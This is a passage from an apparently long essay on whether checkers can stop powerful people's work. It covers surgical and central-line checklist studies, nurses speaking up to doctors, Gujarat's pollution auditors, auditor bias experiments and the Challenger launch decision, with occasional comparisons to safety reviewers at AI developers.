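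Differences in patients' risk cannot explain much of the gap in results. Ontario's patients were at lower risk than those in the eight hospitals, as about three in five went home the same day and a fifth had eye operations. But among those who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71 per cent, slightly higher than in the eight hospitals, and it fell only to 1.58 per cent. The confidence interval for all Ontario patients includes a reduction in the odds of death of up to 20 per cent, which would be well worth having, but excludes a halving.

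Critics replied that Ontario had measured adoption on paper. The province's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. Their figures came from a coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, who recorded whether the team had completed it. Urbach and colleagues do not say that the coordinator could delay an operation. In an editorial alongside the study, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health said that most hospitals struggle to put surgical checklists into practice and that Ontario probably should not have made them compulsory, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

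His doubt about the figures is reasonable. At a Dutch hospital that had made the same checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations. Suppose full completion cuts deaths by 47 per cent, as in the eight hospitals, and partial completion does nothing. If Ontario's teams matched the Dutch rate, deaths across the province would fall by about 18 per cent, which is just inside the confidence interval. Urbach and colleagues estimated a 9 per cent reduction, which would mean that teams fully completed the checklist in only about one operation in five.

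So when a study finds no large benefit, the reason could be that hospitals used the checklist poorly or that it has no large benefit. In their reply, Urbach and colleagues noted how few critics considered that the checklist might work less well than the first study suggested. They had used the same before-and-after method as the studies that critics accepted. They also found no larger effect in hospitals that adopted the checklist early, which one might expect to be keener, and 97 of the 101 hospitals had run some kind of training or special effort to introduce it.

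The Dutch figures also show that comparing patients by whether their teams completed the checklist can be very misleading. Compared with before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77 per cent lower for patients whose teams completed it and 57 per cent higher for those whose teams left it out. The checklist can explain hardly any of these differences, because teams are most likely to skip it in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die.

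Later reviews have not resolved the disagreement. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, reached the conclusion stated in its title. In one American study it covers, surgical teams had training, monitoring and coaching, which Ontario's critics thought were missing. Infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, but the overall death rate barely changed, from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) covers 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, none of them randomised trials.

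### Does the right to stop explain the split?

| Study | Comparison | Could the checker stop the work? | What researchers knew about use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American central-line trial | Randomised, with a delayed group | Probably, under the Michigan rules | Main results count only infections | Large fall beyond the trend |
| Matching Michigan | Staggered start, not randomised | Varied by unit | Observers saw consistent use in 2 of 17 units | Large fall, no faster than in waiting units |
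| CHECKLIST-ICU | Randomised | No, reminders only | Organisers followed up irregular use | No significant change in deaths or line infections |
| Weiss and colleagues | Prompted and unprompted patients in one unit | No, reminders only | A prompter spoke to the doctors | Fewer deaths |
| Eight surgical hospitals | Before and after | Not reported | Staff knew of the study | Deaths down by about half |
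| Ontario | Before and after | Not reported | Hospitals reported their own use | No significant change |

The trials offer limited support for stop authority. The one randomised trial that showed a clear benefit tested a programme that included it, and the large Brazilian trial, which relied on reminders, did not show one. But the two trials differ in almost everything else. Inserting a line takes minutes and follows fixed steps, and an unwashed hand can lead directly to the infection that the researchers count. The Brazilian checklist dealt with decisions about patients who might die for many reasons. It is also unclear what a nurse on a ward round would stop, since the usual fault is that a doctor has failed to do something.

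Matching Michigan and the American trial are a fairer comparison because their checklists were nearly the same. Infections fell faster than the existing trend only in the American trial. This could be because American nurses regularly stopped doctors and English nurses mostly did not. It could also be because English hospitals had already been exposed to the same steps, or because they resented a programme run by a government agency. Nobody in either country counted how often nurses stopped doctors, so the data cannot distinguish among these explanations.

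Authority to stop a procedure cannot explain all of the results. In the study by Weiss and colleagues, patients did better even though the checker could only speak up. Infections in south-western Pennsylvania fell by two-thirds in a project that included no formal right to stop a procedure.

Whether teams actually used the checklist, rather than reported using it, explains the results somewhat better. This fits England, where researchers who observed the procedures found many checklists being done at the wrong point, and it may fit Ontario. It does not fit Brazil, where the organisers followed up with units whose checklist use slipped and deaths still did not fall. Even so, a completion rate supplied by the organisation being checked is poor evidence that anyone is checking. Ontario's hospitals could report 98 per cent completion whether their teams were pausing to talk or a nurse was filling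 in the form alone.

None of these studies isolated the effect of stop authority. To do that, researchers would have to give every unit the same checklist and the same kind of observer, then randomly assign which observers could halt a procedure and which could only remind staff.

### Infection rates since the pandemic

Such a trial would be harder to run now than in 2001, because central-line infections have become much rarer. *Impact of a Multimodal Infection Control Intervention on Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections* (2026) gives rates of about 0.5 to 2.0 per 1,000 catheter-days for intensive care units in high-income countries. The range in low- and middle-income countries is 1.6 to 44.6, which means many hospitals still have rates as high as Michigan's were, or far higher.

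The American decline was uneven, and hospital infection rates rose significantly during the Covid-19 pandemic (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, 2024). The CDC tracks these infections by dividing the number hospitals report by the number expected from 2015 national data. For central-line infections, this ratio fell by 9 per cent between 2021 and 2022 (Becker's Hospital Review), by 15 per cent in 2023 (American Hospital Association, 2024) and by another 9 per cent in 2024, the latest year with figures (American Hospital Association, 2026). The 2024 ratio was about 30 per cent below that of 2021.

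National figures like these cannot show whether checklists failed during the pandemic. Units were crowded, patients were sicker and staff were overworked, and any of these could have raised infections even where nurses kept checking every step.

Low rates make small improvements very hard to detect. Suppose that units with reminders alone have 1.0 infection per 1,000 catheter-days, and that stop authority would bring this down to 0.8. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

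(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0010 + 0.0008) ÷ (0.0010 − 0.0008)² ≈ 353,000 catheter-days.

That is nearly as many in each group as in the whole Michigan study, and randomizing whole units would raise the number further. If the starting rate were 4.48, as in the early group of the American trial, detecting the same proportional fall would require only about 79,000 in each group.

The trial would also raise an ethical problem. In its *checklist for CLABSI* (central line-associated bloodstream infections), CDC advises hospitals to "empower staff to stop" a non-emergency insertion if the doctor does not follow proper procedure. Half the nurses would have to give up that right and watch a doctor continue after a reminder had failed.

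## What observers saw when nurses were asked to stop doctors

Counts of how often nurses stopped doctors are missing, but researchers who interviewed staff or observed intensive care units partly fill the gap. They often saw nurses correct a doctor's small oversight, usually with a polite offer that the doctor accepted. They also saw nurses give up when a senior doctor refused, and the outcome depended a good deal on whether another senior doctor backed the nurse.

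### The organisers' explanation of Michigan

Nobody did fieldwork in Michigan while the programme was running. In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) tried afterwards to reconstruct why it had worked. Two of the five authors, Pronovost and Christine Goeschel, had led the programme, and the other three were social scientists who questioned them about it. People who ran a successful programme are not the most reliable judges of why it succeeded, and the authors describe their six proposed mechanisms as hypotheses.

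Two of the six amount to peer pressure between hospitals. Forty units joined at first, and as word spread, staying out became awkward for the rest. Hundreds of people joined weekly coaching calls, and up to 500 at a time attended residential workshops, where the organisers handed out T-shirts listing every hospital in the project. Teams used these meetings to advise one another on how to handle colleagues who would not follow the steps. The authors think staff came to follow the rules partly to keep the respect of people doing the same job elsewhere.

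The organisers also had to persuade doctors that line infections were a problem to solve. Infection-control staff already thought so, but doctors and nurses in intensive care were more inclined to see the infections as a normal part of the work. At the workshops they heard about Josie King, an eighteen-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also saw how widely infection rates differed between units, which made it hard to argue that the high rates were unavoidable.

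The organisers then used infection data to keep up the pressure. They gave each hospital its own rate alongside anonymous figures for the others, and did not make any of the figures public. Many teams posted their results in staff rooms, and many units made a ritual of updating a counter of infection-free weeks.

The checklist was part of a fifth mechanism, changes in what people did at the bedside. Correcting a doctor during a procedure had been a breach of etiquette, and the programme made it part of the nurse's job. To show that they meant it, senior doctors asked nurses to challenge them too. Each unit wrote its own version of the checklist but had to keep the main steps.

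The last mechanism was "hard edges", the paper's term for sanctions. If a unit did not send its data, the organisers contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if that failed they asked the unit to leave. They also told nurses to phone them if a doctor would not stop. No nurse did, but some said on the conference calls that they had threatened to and that the threat had worked. Some doctors phoned to complain that the programme was stirring up a revolution among nurses.

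These calls are the closest thing to evidence that Michigan's nurses used their authority. They match Pronovost's account of Hopkins, where nobody paged him either. A right of appeal can work without anyone using it, because the doctor knows the nurse would win. But the evidence is second-hand, from nurses keen enough to join the calls, and the organisers would also have received no appeals from a unit where no nurse challenged anyone.

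### One English unit in seventeen

When England copied the programme as Matching Michigan, Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, two of which had not taken part, and interviewed 98 staff. In 11 of the 17 participating units, staff credited little of what they did to the programme. In five, they said it had strengthened work already under way, and in only one did they say it had transformed their practice.

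That unit had tried to reduce infections before and failed. When its staff began counting infections, they found a much higher rate than they had assumed, and a young consultant (a senior doctor) took charge. He chose experienced nurses as observers at first, because they would be more confident about interrupting. He and the other consultants also had nurses observe them when they inserted lines, so that junior doctors could see the rules applied to everyone.

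Elsewhere, senior doctors were often divided or unconvinced. One nurse described how difficult it was when one consultant was enthusiastic and six thought the programme was rubbish. A junior doctor admitted to putting in lines with gloves as the only protective clothing, because one consultant did it that way and anyone who refused could expect a miserable day. A nurse with a checklist could do little about that, since the junior doctor already knew the right steps and was following a boss who broke the rule.

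Most of the mechanisms proposed for Michigan were weak or missing in Matching Michigan. Units met at two short training events and hardly saw each other again, and the organisers dropped the conference calls because few people joined. Staff associated the government agency in charge with years of harsh infection targets. In one unit, somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Only three units displayed their infection rates where staff could see them, and some dismissed a high rate as bad data.

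Hygiene during insertions was mostly very good, with consistent handwashing and routine use of chlorhexidine, even though few units had a nurse working through a checklist at the time. The researchers stayed only a few days in each unit, and doctors may have been more careful with a visitor in the room. Still, it seems that doctors who have heard the same advice for years will often follow it even when nobody is checking.

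### What the forms recorded

Staff at nine of the 17 English units did not realise that the checklist was meant to be used during the insertion. A form completed later can be wrong even if no one means to deceive, and studies of surgery show how much records can differ from what happened.

Hospitals in Colorado reported that surgical checklists were standard practice. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers into ten of them and concluded from 854 observations that compliance fell short (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, found that staff had put the compulsory form in the patient's chart in 93 per cent of cases but had filled in every item in only 22 per cent, leaving gaps that anyone who opened the chart could see.

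Video evidence is more worrying. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 planned operations, recorded in one operating room in 2021, with the patients' electronic records. According to the records, teams completed 89 per cent of the checklist items, but on video they completed 47 per cent. So nearly half of the items recorded as done, at least 42 of every 89, had no matching action on the video. Although teams left out many items, they held the first two of the checklist's three pauses in every operation, and on average three-quarters of the people in the room stopped to take part.

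One operating room is a small sample, and a camera may miss a check that someone makes silently. But the error in the records made compliance look higher than it was, so a hospital looking only at its records would have concluded that it had little left to fix.

Nurses who fill in the form while watching can be more honest. In *Effectiveness of enhanced check during acute phase*, a study of central lines, nurses completed the form for all 1,018 insertions, and the forms showed only 56 per cent compliance with one item, ultrasound guidance for lines in the neck. Under American guidance, *Strategies to prevent central line-associated bloodstream infections in acute-care hospitals* (2022), hospitals should measure compliance by counting the insertions for which a checklist documents handwashing, full sterile barriers and chlorhexidine. This measure is sound only if the person filling in the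 form watched the procedure and felt free to record that a step was missed.

### Polite offers and refusals

The English researchers also recorded what nurses said to doctors. In *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, Tarrant, Leslie and colleagues (2017) found that the most common correction was so mild that it hardly looked like one. For example, when a registrar (a doctor in training) picked up the port of a patient's central line without cleaning it, the nurse immediately said, "I'll get you a wipe for that". The nurse treated the mistake as an oversight, so the registrar could accept the help without embarrassment.

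The same politeness failed with a consultant who had made up his mind. He came over to look while a registrar was inserting a line, but did not put on a gown. A nurse opened a pack and held it out, and he said no four times. She told him she would leave it on the edge of the trolley in case he changed his mind, but he did not. In another unit, a nurse doubted that a patient needed a line at all and told the registrar so. The registrar ignored the remark and attempted the insertion, which was difficult and failed.

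More senior nurses used stronger methods. One described shaming surgeons in front of their trainees after speaking to them quietly had failed: "Stop, you're not touching that patient, you haven't washed your hands". Another repeatedly reminded a doctor to wash his or her hands and finally told the medical director. She said the doctor "virtually stripped off and showered" the next day.

### Why nurses stay silent

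Observers can record what a nurse says to a doctor, but finding out what she decided not to say takes interviews and surveys. Nearly all of them mention rank. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, gave 1,013 cancer nurses and doctors written descriptions of colleagues' mistakes. Depending on the details, 74 to 96 per cent said they would speak up to a supervisor who had failed to check a prescription. Those figures are probably too high, since imagining an objection is easier than making one. Staff without managerial posts found the decision harder and more uncomfortable. In *South Korean Nurses’ Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety*, one nurse said that pointing out someone else's error would be "like meddling", while another said she could speak to doctors now that she was a head nurse.

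Fear of how others will react also matters, and experience does not necessarily reduce it. Most of the 118 nursing students who answered the survey in *Speaking up about patient safety concerns* had noticed errors or broken rules, and most kept quiet. More advanced students were less likely to speak up than beginners, perhaps because they had seen how people responded.

A third reason for staying silent is doubt about one's own knowledge. Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues (2022), in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, interviewed 165 staff at three hospitals in two countries. One had watched a doctor insert a chest drain while the patient seemed to be in excruciating pain, and wondered whether the doctor was doing it wrong, but said nothing because "I've never put one in in my life". Others no longer saw a problem as a problem. When a colleague complained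 about a doctor's behaviour, a nursing team leader replied that this was just how he was and would not approach him.

Some nurses who seem silent object later. *Patterns and Potential Relationships of Organizational Silence Types Among Clinical Nurses*, a 2026 review of interview studies, describes nurses who raised a concern in private after the task was over, or asked a colleague to raise it. The hospital may learn from these objections, but they come after the patient's central line is already in.

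### Was it the list or the change in rank?

Some readers of Gawande's article decided that the checklist was secondary. They thought Hopkins had given low-status staff the right to correct high-status staff, and that a list of trivial-looking steps made the change easier to accept. Bosk and his co-authors came close to agreeing in their 2009 *Lancet* commentary, where they wrote that the Michigan programme used hospital administrations to "shift power relations", among other things. A passage reproduced in the blog post *Checklists ain't all* (2010) compares the emphasis on checklists to the object that everyone chases in a Hitchcock film, a "distraction from the plot". But Bosk and his co-authors did not dismiss the list altogether, since simplifying what staff must do was one of their three requirements for safer care.

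The fieldwork offers some support for the status argument. Most English units had the steps in writing, but in most of them the programme made little difference. The doctors who telephoned Michigan's organisers were upset about what the nurses were doing. The nurse holding out the gown had a clear rule supporting her, but it didn't help her.

The list arguably gave nurses an impartial basis for objecting, because a nurse who points to an item does not have to claim that she knows more than the doctor. Dixon-Woods and colleagues argue that Michigan's nurses felt safe speaking up because the evidence behind the steps was so strong, and the Hopkins nurses said something similar about their form. The interviews about silence support this indirectly, since neither the person watching the chest drain nor the nurse who doubted that her patient needed a line had an agreed standard to point to. Pronovost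 told Penn Today that checklists work partly by making minimum expectations clear.

Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different moments. A list makes it easier for a nurse to raise an objection, and the nurse's rank or backing determines what happens if the doctor says no. In English units that had a list without much backing, the list often became paperwork. The senior nurse who stopped the surgeons did so without a list, but she had her own standing and was enforcing handwashing, a rule that nobody could claim not to know. A junior nurse would probably need both a list and backing. No study has compared units that had only one of the two, so this is a judgement from scattered incidents.

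### When a checker of lower rank can stop someone

The fieldwork supports five conditions. The successful units tended to meet several at once, so it cannot rank them.

1. **Anyone present can see whether the step was done.** A nurse needs no special expertise to notice a bare hand or a missing gown. Staff hesitated when they had to judge a doctor's technique.

2. **The people being checked agree that the step matters.** English doctors accepted handwashing, but many doubted the evidence for hats and masks. When one registrar asked for a surgical cap before inserting a line, two consultants joked about his "lucky hat".

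3. **Stopping is cheap, for the checker as well as the doctor.** Putting on a gown takes a minute. But Tarrant and colleagues met an infection-control nurse who saw doctors wearing watches against the rules and let it pass, because she needed them to cooperate with her data collection. She came from outside the unit, and that made her more cautious. None of these researchers watched anyone try to stop something as costly to halt as an AI release.

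4. **Results arrive soon and people can count them.** Michigan's staff could watch their infection-free weeks add up. In England almost two-thirds of units reported no infections in any given month, which gave them little reason to change. Even a countable result depends on who counts: Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) put the differences between English units' counts down mostly to local habit rather than deceit. An AI developer that skips a safety test may see no harm for months, or may never connect the harm to the test.

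5. **Senior people side with the checker.** This has the most direct support. It was present in the one English unit that changed completely, and it got the reluctant doctor to wash. The gown stayed on the trolley because the man refusing it was the most senior doctor at the bedside.

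## Experiments on checkers, incentives and bias

Experimenters can in principle change one thing at a time to separate influences that occur together on a real ward. However, two of the most useful experiments on this subject changed three or four things at once.

### Nurses and a wrong order

In a 1966 study, Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a man calling himself Dr Smith phone 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, said he was in a desperate hurry and promised to sign the authorisation when he arrived. The box listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. None of the nurses had met Dr Smith, the hospital did not allow drug orders by telephone, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give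 the drug, which was a placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them.

About half of those 21 said afterwards that they had not noticed the dose was too high. A second person reading the label would probably have caught that lapse. The rest had noticed, but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by phone and became annoyed with anyone who refused.

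Hofling's team described the same situation on paper to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 of them said they would refuse. The comparison is rough because most of this group were students and nobody was pressing them for an answer. Still, it supports the doubts about surveys in which staff say they would speak up.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the phone call with 18 nurses under more ordinary conditions. The caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only two prepared to give the overdose. Both samples are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of nurses who complied runs from about 77 to 100 per cent in Hofling's experiment and from about 1 to 35 per cent in Rank and Jacobson's. Because all three conditions changed together,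 the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

Conditions for nurses at Hopkins were more like those in the second experiment. They knew the residents and the five steps, and they could page Pronovost. Someone testing an AI model for dangerous abilities also has colleagues to ask, but she may be judging a hazard that none of them has met before, so her position is closer to that of the nurses told to give Astroten, a drug they didn't know.

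Later researchers used simulations to stage emergencies without risk to patients. Simply Psychology describes one by Delaloye and colleagues (2020), in which 48 hospital teams tried to resuscitate a simulated child. An actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong heart drug, and half the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when the actor behaved more hierarchically, but the researchers had not randomised his behaviour.

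The Hopkins nurses had to interrupt someone else's work, which is different from following an order. Violato and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to this. They had 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students watch an actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight students (64 per cent) challenged him directly. A third failed to challenge him even though they had recently had training. The researchers also varied how much the students had to keep in mind and whether they did a writing task beforehand. The writing task made no significant difference, but students with more to keep in mind unexpectedly challenged him more often.

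Training experienced staff to speak up does not seem to be an easy answer either. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up or to a control group, then tested them in a simulated operation. The workshop produced no significant improvement. None of these experiments compared staff who had a formal right to stop a superior with staff who did not, so they don't show whether Pronovost's promise to answer his pager would have changed the result. They do suggest that encouraging staff to speak up is a weak substitute for that kind of backing.

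### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The nurses in Hofling's experiment had nothing to gain from the overdose, but an auditor paid by the companies she audits has a financial stake in every report she writes. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their air and water pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify anyone who filed false figures. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

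Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half the plants into a new system for two years and left the others in the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The plant could no longer shop for a lenient one, or drop one who reported bad news.
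2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained. This covered the cost of the measurements and left a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" could happen but not where.
4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The half whose readings came closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the worst quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

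Near the end, the researchers also backchecked a sample of plants in the old system, without telling the auditors. For particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 73 per cent of readings as falling between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself. Backchecks found 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. It looks as though auditors had been writing down numbers that were legal but not suspiciously good.

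Across all pollutants, backchecks at plants under the old system put 56 per cent of readings within the limit, whereas auditors put about 85 per cent there. This gap of 29 percentage points measures false reporting. Under the new system it fell by about 80 per cent, to about 5 points. Auditors were still not entirely honest. They put 39 per cent of particulate readings in the safe-looking band, compared with 14 per cent in backchecks. Roughly three plants in ten filed no report in a given year. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plant that didn't file, the estimated improvement shrank from 23 points to 19.

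Dishonesty here depended much more on the terms of the job than on the character of the auditor. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when working under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the change.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. Most of the reduction came from cleaner waste water and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average effect also depends partly on a few old-system plants with enormous readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard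 deviations.

Honest reports led only the worst plants to clean up, probably because only they had reason to fear the board's penalties. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power. For plants over the limit but below one and a half times it, the figure was under 10 per cent.

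Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed to the fall in false reports or in pollution. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors would simply keep the higher pay if there were no backchecks, and a reputation for leniency would remain as valuable as ever if backchecks were introduced without random assignment. Only the bonus has much separate evidence. When it began, reported pollution at the new-system plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests the bonus had an effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so the comparison was not randomised.

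J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement from the research network behind the trial, said new guidelines required random assignment and double-checking of auditors' work. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the trial's funders, found that the board had introduced only random assignment and fixed fees, in January 2015. Four years later, its officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. No official would say why, but 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

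An AI developer that picks and pays an outside evaluator is in much the same position as a plant under Gujarat's old system. The developer's own staff are harder to make independent, because nobody can assign them to companies at random. Backchecks would be easier to adopt. Someone outside the testing team could rerun one safety test in five, without notice, and compare the scores. But this works only if a second person can measure the results again and a body like the pollution board is willing to act on the findings.

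### Bias without a bribe

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. This problem is less obvious than inventing a reading, which an auditor must do knowingly. Three of the four authors then reported experiments on the question.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first gave 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms five hypothetical problems to which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. None stood to gain money by approving the company's accounts, but those working for the company approved them 29 per cent of the time, and those working for the investor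 21 per cent.

The effect is modest. When the auditors gave their own view of the right figures, their answers leaned the same way, but the difference could be due to chance. However, these auditors had reason to be on their guard. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

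The researchers ran two further experiments, each with 112 people recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. They divided participants into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same material about a company for sale. Agents first advised their own side, then privately gave the researchers a valuation. The researchers told them to be as impartial as possible and offered a cash bonus for coming close to the estimate of eight accounting and finance professors, who had valued the company at $14 million. They also asked the agents how far they thought their role had pushed their valuation up or down.

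| Private valuations by agents, in millions of dollars | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Actual gap | Gap the agents thought their roles had caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment that varied pay | 9.8 | 17.6 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Experiment that varied the relationship | 11.3 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

The agents knew they were biased, but in the experiment that varied pay they recognised only about an eighth of their bias. They were also overconfident. In the other experiment, 57 per cent bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25 per cent were.

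Paying the agents differently did not clearly reduce their bias. Some got a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains and some hoped for future business. The flat-fee agents were biased too, and Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between the three arrangements. This is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because with only 56 agents in six groups they could easily have missed a sizeable effect. Agents who never met their clients favoured them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for those who did, but this difference could also be chance.

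Changing the auditors' terms in Gujarat led to a large improvement, but their task was very different from the one in these experiments. A pollution reading has a right answer that an auditor can choose to report, and a second visit can recover it roughly enough to expose her if she doesn't. The value of a company depends on which facts seem important, and an agent who has spent half an hour looking for reasons to pay less will sincerely find those reasons more convincing. Besides changing the auditors' pay, the Gujarat reforms meant that they no longer owed their jobs to the plants they audited.

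On this evidence, a safety reviewer at an AI company may not judge the safeguards impartially even if her salary is guaranteed not to depend on the launch, particularly if she helped design them or has already argued for the release. A reviewer who has never argued for either side is more like the professional auditors, who were also biased, but much less.

Professionals also seem to be poor judges of the rules meant to restrain them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues found motivated bias when physicians and financial planners assessed conflict-of-interest policies.

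### Can a checklist correct a judgement?

Experiments on checklists and judgement come mostly from medical diagnosis, and the results depend on what is on the list. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merriënboer, 2013), experts rechecking their readings of heart tracings corrected more of their mistakes when they had a list of features to verify. Sherbino and colleagues (2014) instead taught medical students about common biases and strategies for resisting them. The trained students showed the same biases as the untrained ones.

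The lesson seems to be that a checklist should specify where to look, not merely remind people to be objective. But a doctor reading a heart tracing wants the right answer. These trials tested whether checklists catch oversights and reasoning errors, so they provide very little evidence about people who would prefer one answer to another.

In psychology, accountability means expecting to have to justify a judgement to someone else. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on it and found that it can reduce bias or make it worse. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement. People who know what the audience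 wants to hear tend to shift towards it, and those who have already committed to a position put their effort into defending it.

Auditors behave the same way. Moore and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which auditors who felt answerable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt answerable to others in their own firm. Scientific American recommends opening a decision to public scrutiny when nobody can remove the conflict of interest, and warns that declaring oneself unbiased may make matters worse.

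By these standards, a reviewer who reports to an executive with a launch date is accountable in the wrong way, because she knows what the executive wants. She would do better reporting to someone with no stake in the date. Before anyone has seen the test scores, people can still think fairly openly about which score should block a release, so that is a better time for the company to write it down. These are inferences from laboratory studies, none of which involved a decision on that scale.

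In *Before You Make That Big Decision*, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2011) proposed a well-known checklist of twelve questions for executives to work through before they approve a team's recommendation, including whether the team has a self-interested reason to reach its conclusion and whether anyone on the team disagreed. They argue that someone outside the team should ask the questions because people rarely see their own biases but can often spot other people's. The agents who noticed an eighth of their own bias are consistent with the claim that people rarely see their own.

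The article proposes these questions but reports no trial of them. It does cite a McKinsey study of more than 1,000 business investments, in which companies that worked to reduce bias in their decisions earned higher returns. But those companies may well have been better run in other ways.

Kahneman and his co-authors give the checklist to the executive who will approve the decision, because they assume that the executive, unlike the team, is not attached to the plan. If the executive is pressing for an AI release, someone independent of both the executive and the team has to ask the twelve questions.

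## Case records of in-house checkers in aviation, spaceflight and manufacturing

Aircraft makers, space agencies and drug companies have long employed people to check the products they want to ship. When such a product fails badly, official inquiries often record what the checkers said and who overruled them. The checkers' influence depended largely on who employed them, who could override them, the consequences of stopping a product, and whether any outside body backed them.

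### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had to certify in writing before each flight that they were ready.

Testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes the evening before the launch in unusual detail. Thiokol's engineers in Utah had heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight soot had blown past the main seal. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster,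 who ran the company's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch either.

NASA's booster managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama disliked this advice but did not overrule it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes.

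During the break, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two of the engineers, argued their case again with photographs and a sketch. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The engineers' stop on the launch had held against the customer until then, but four managers at their own company conferred and withdrew it. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

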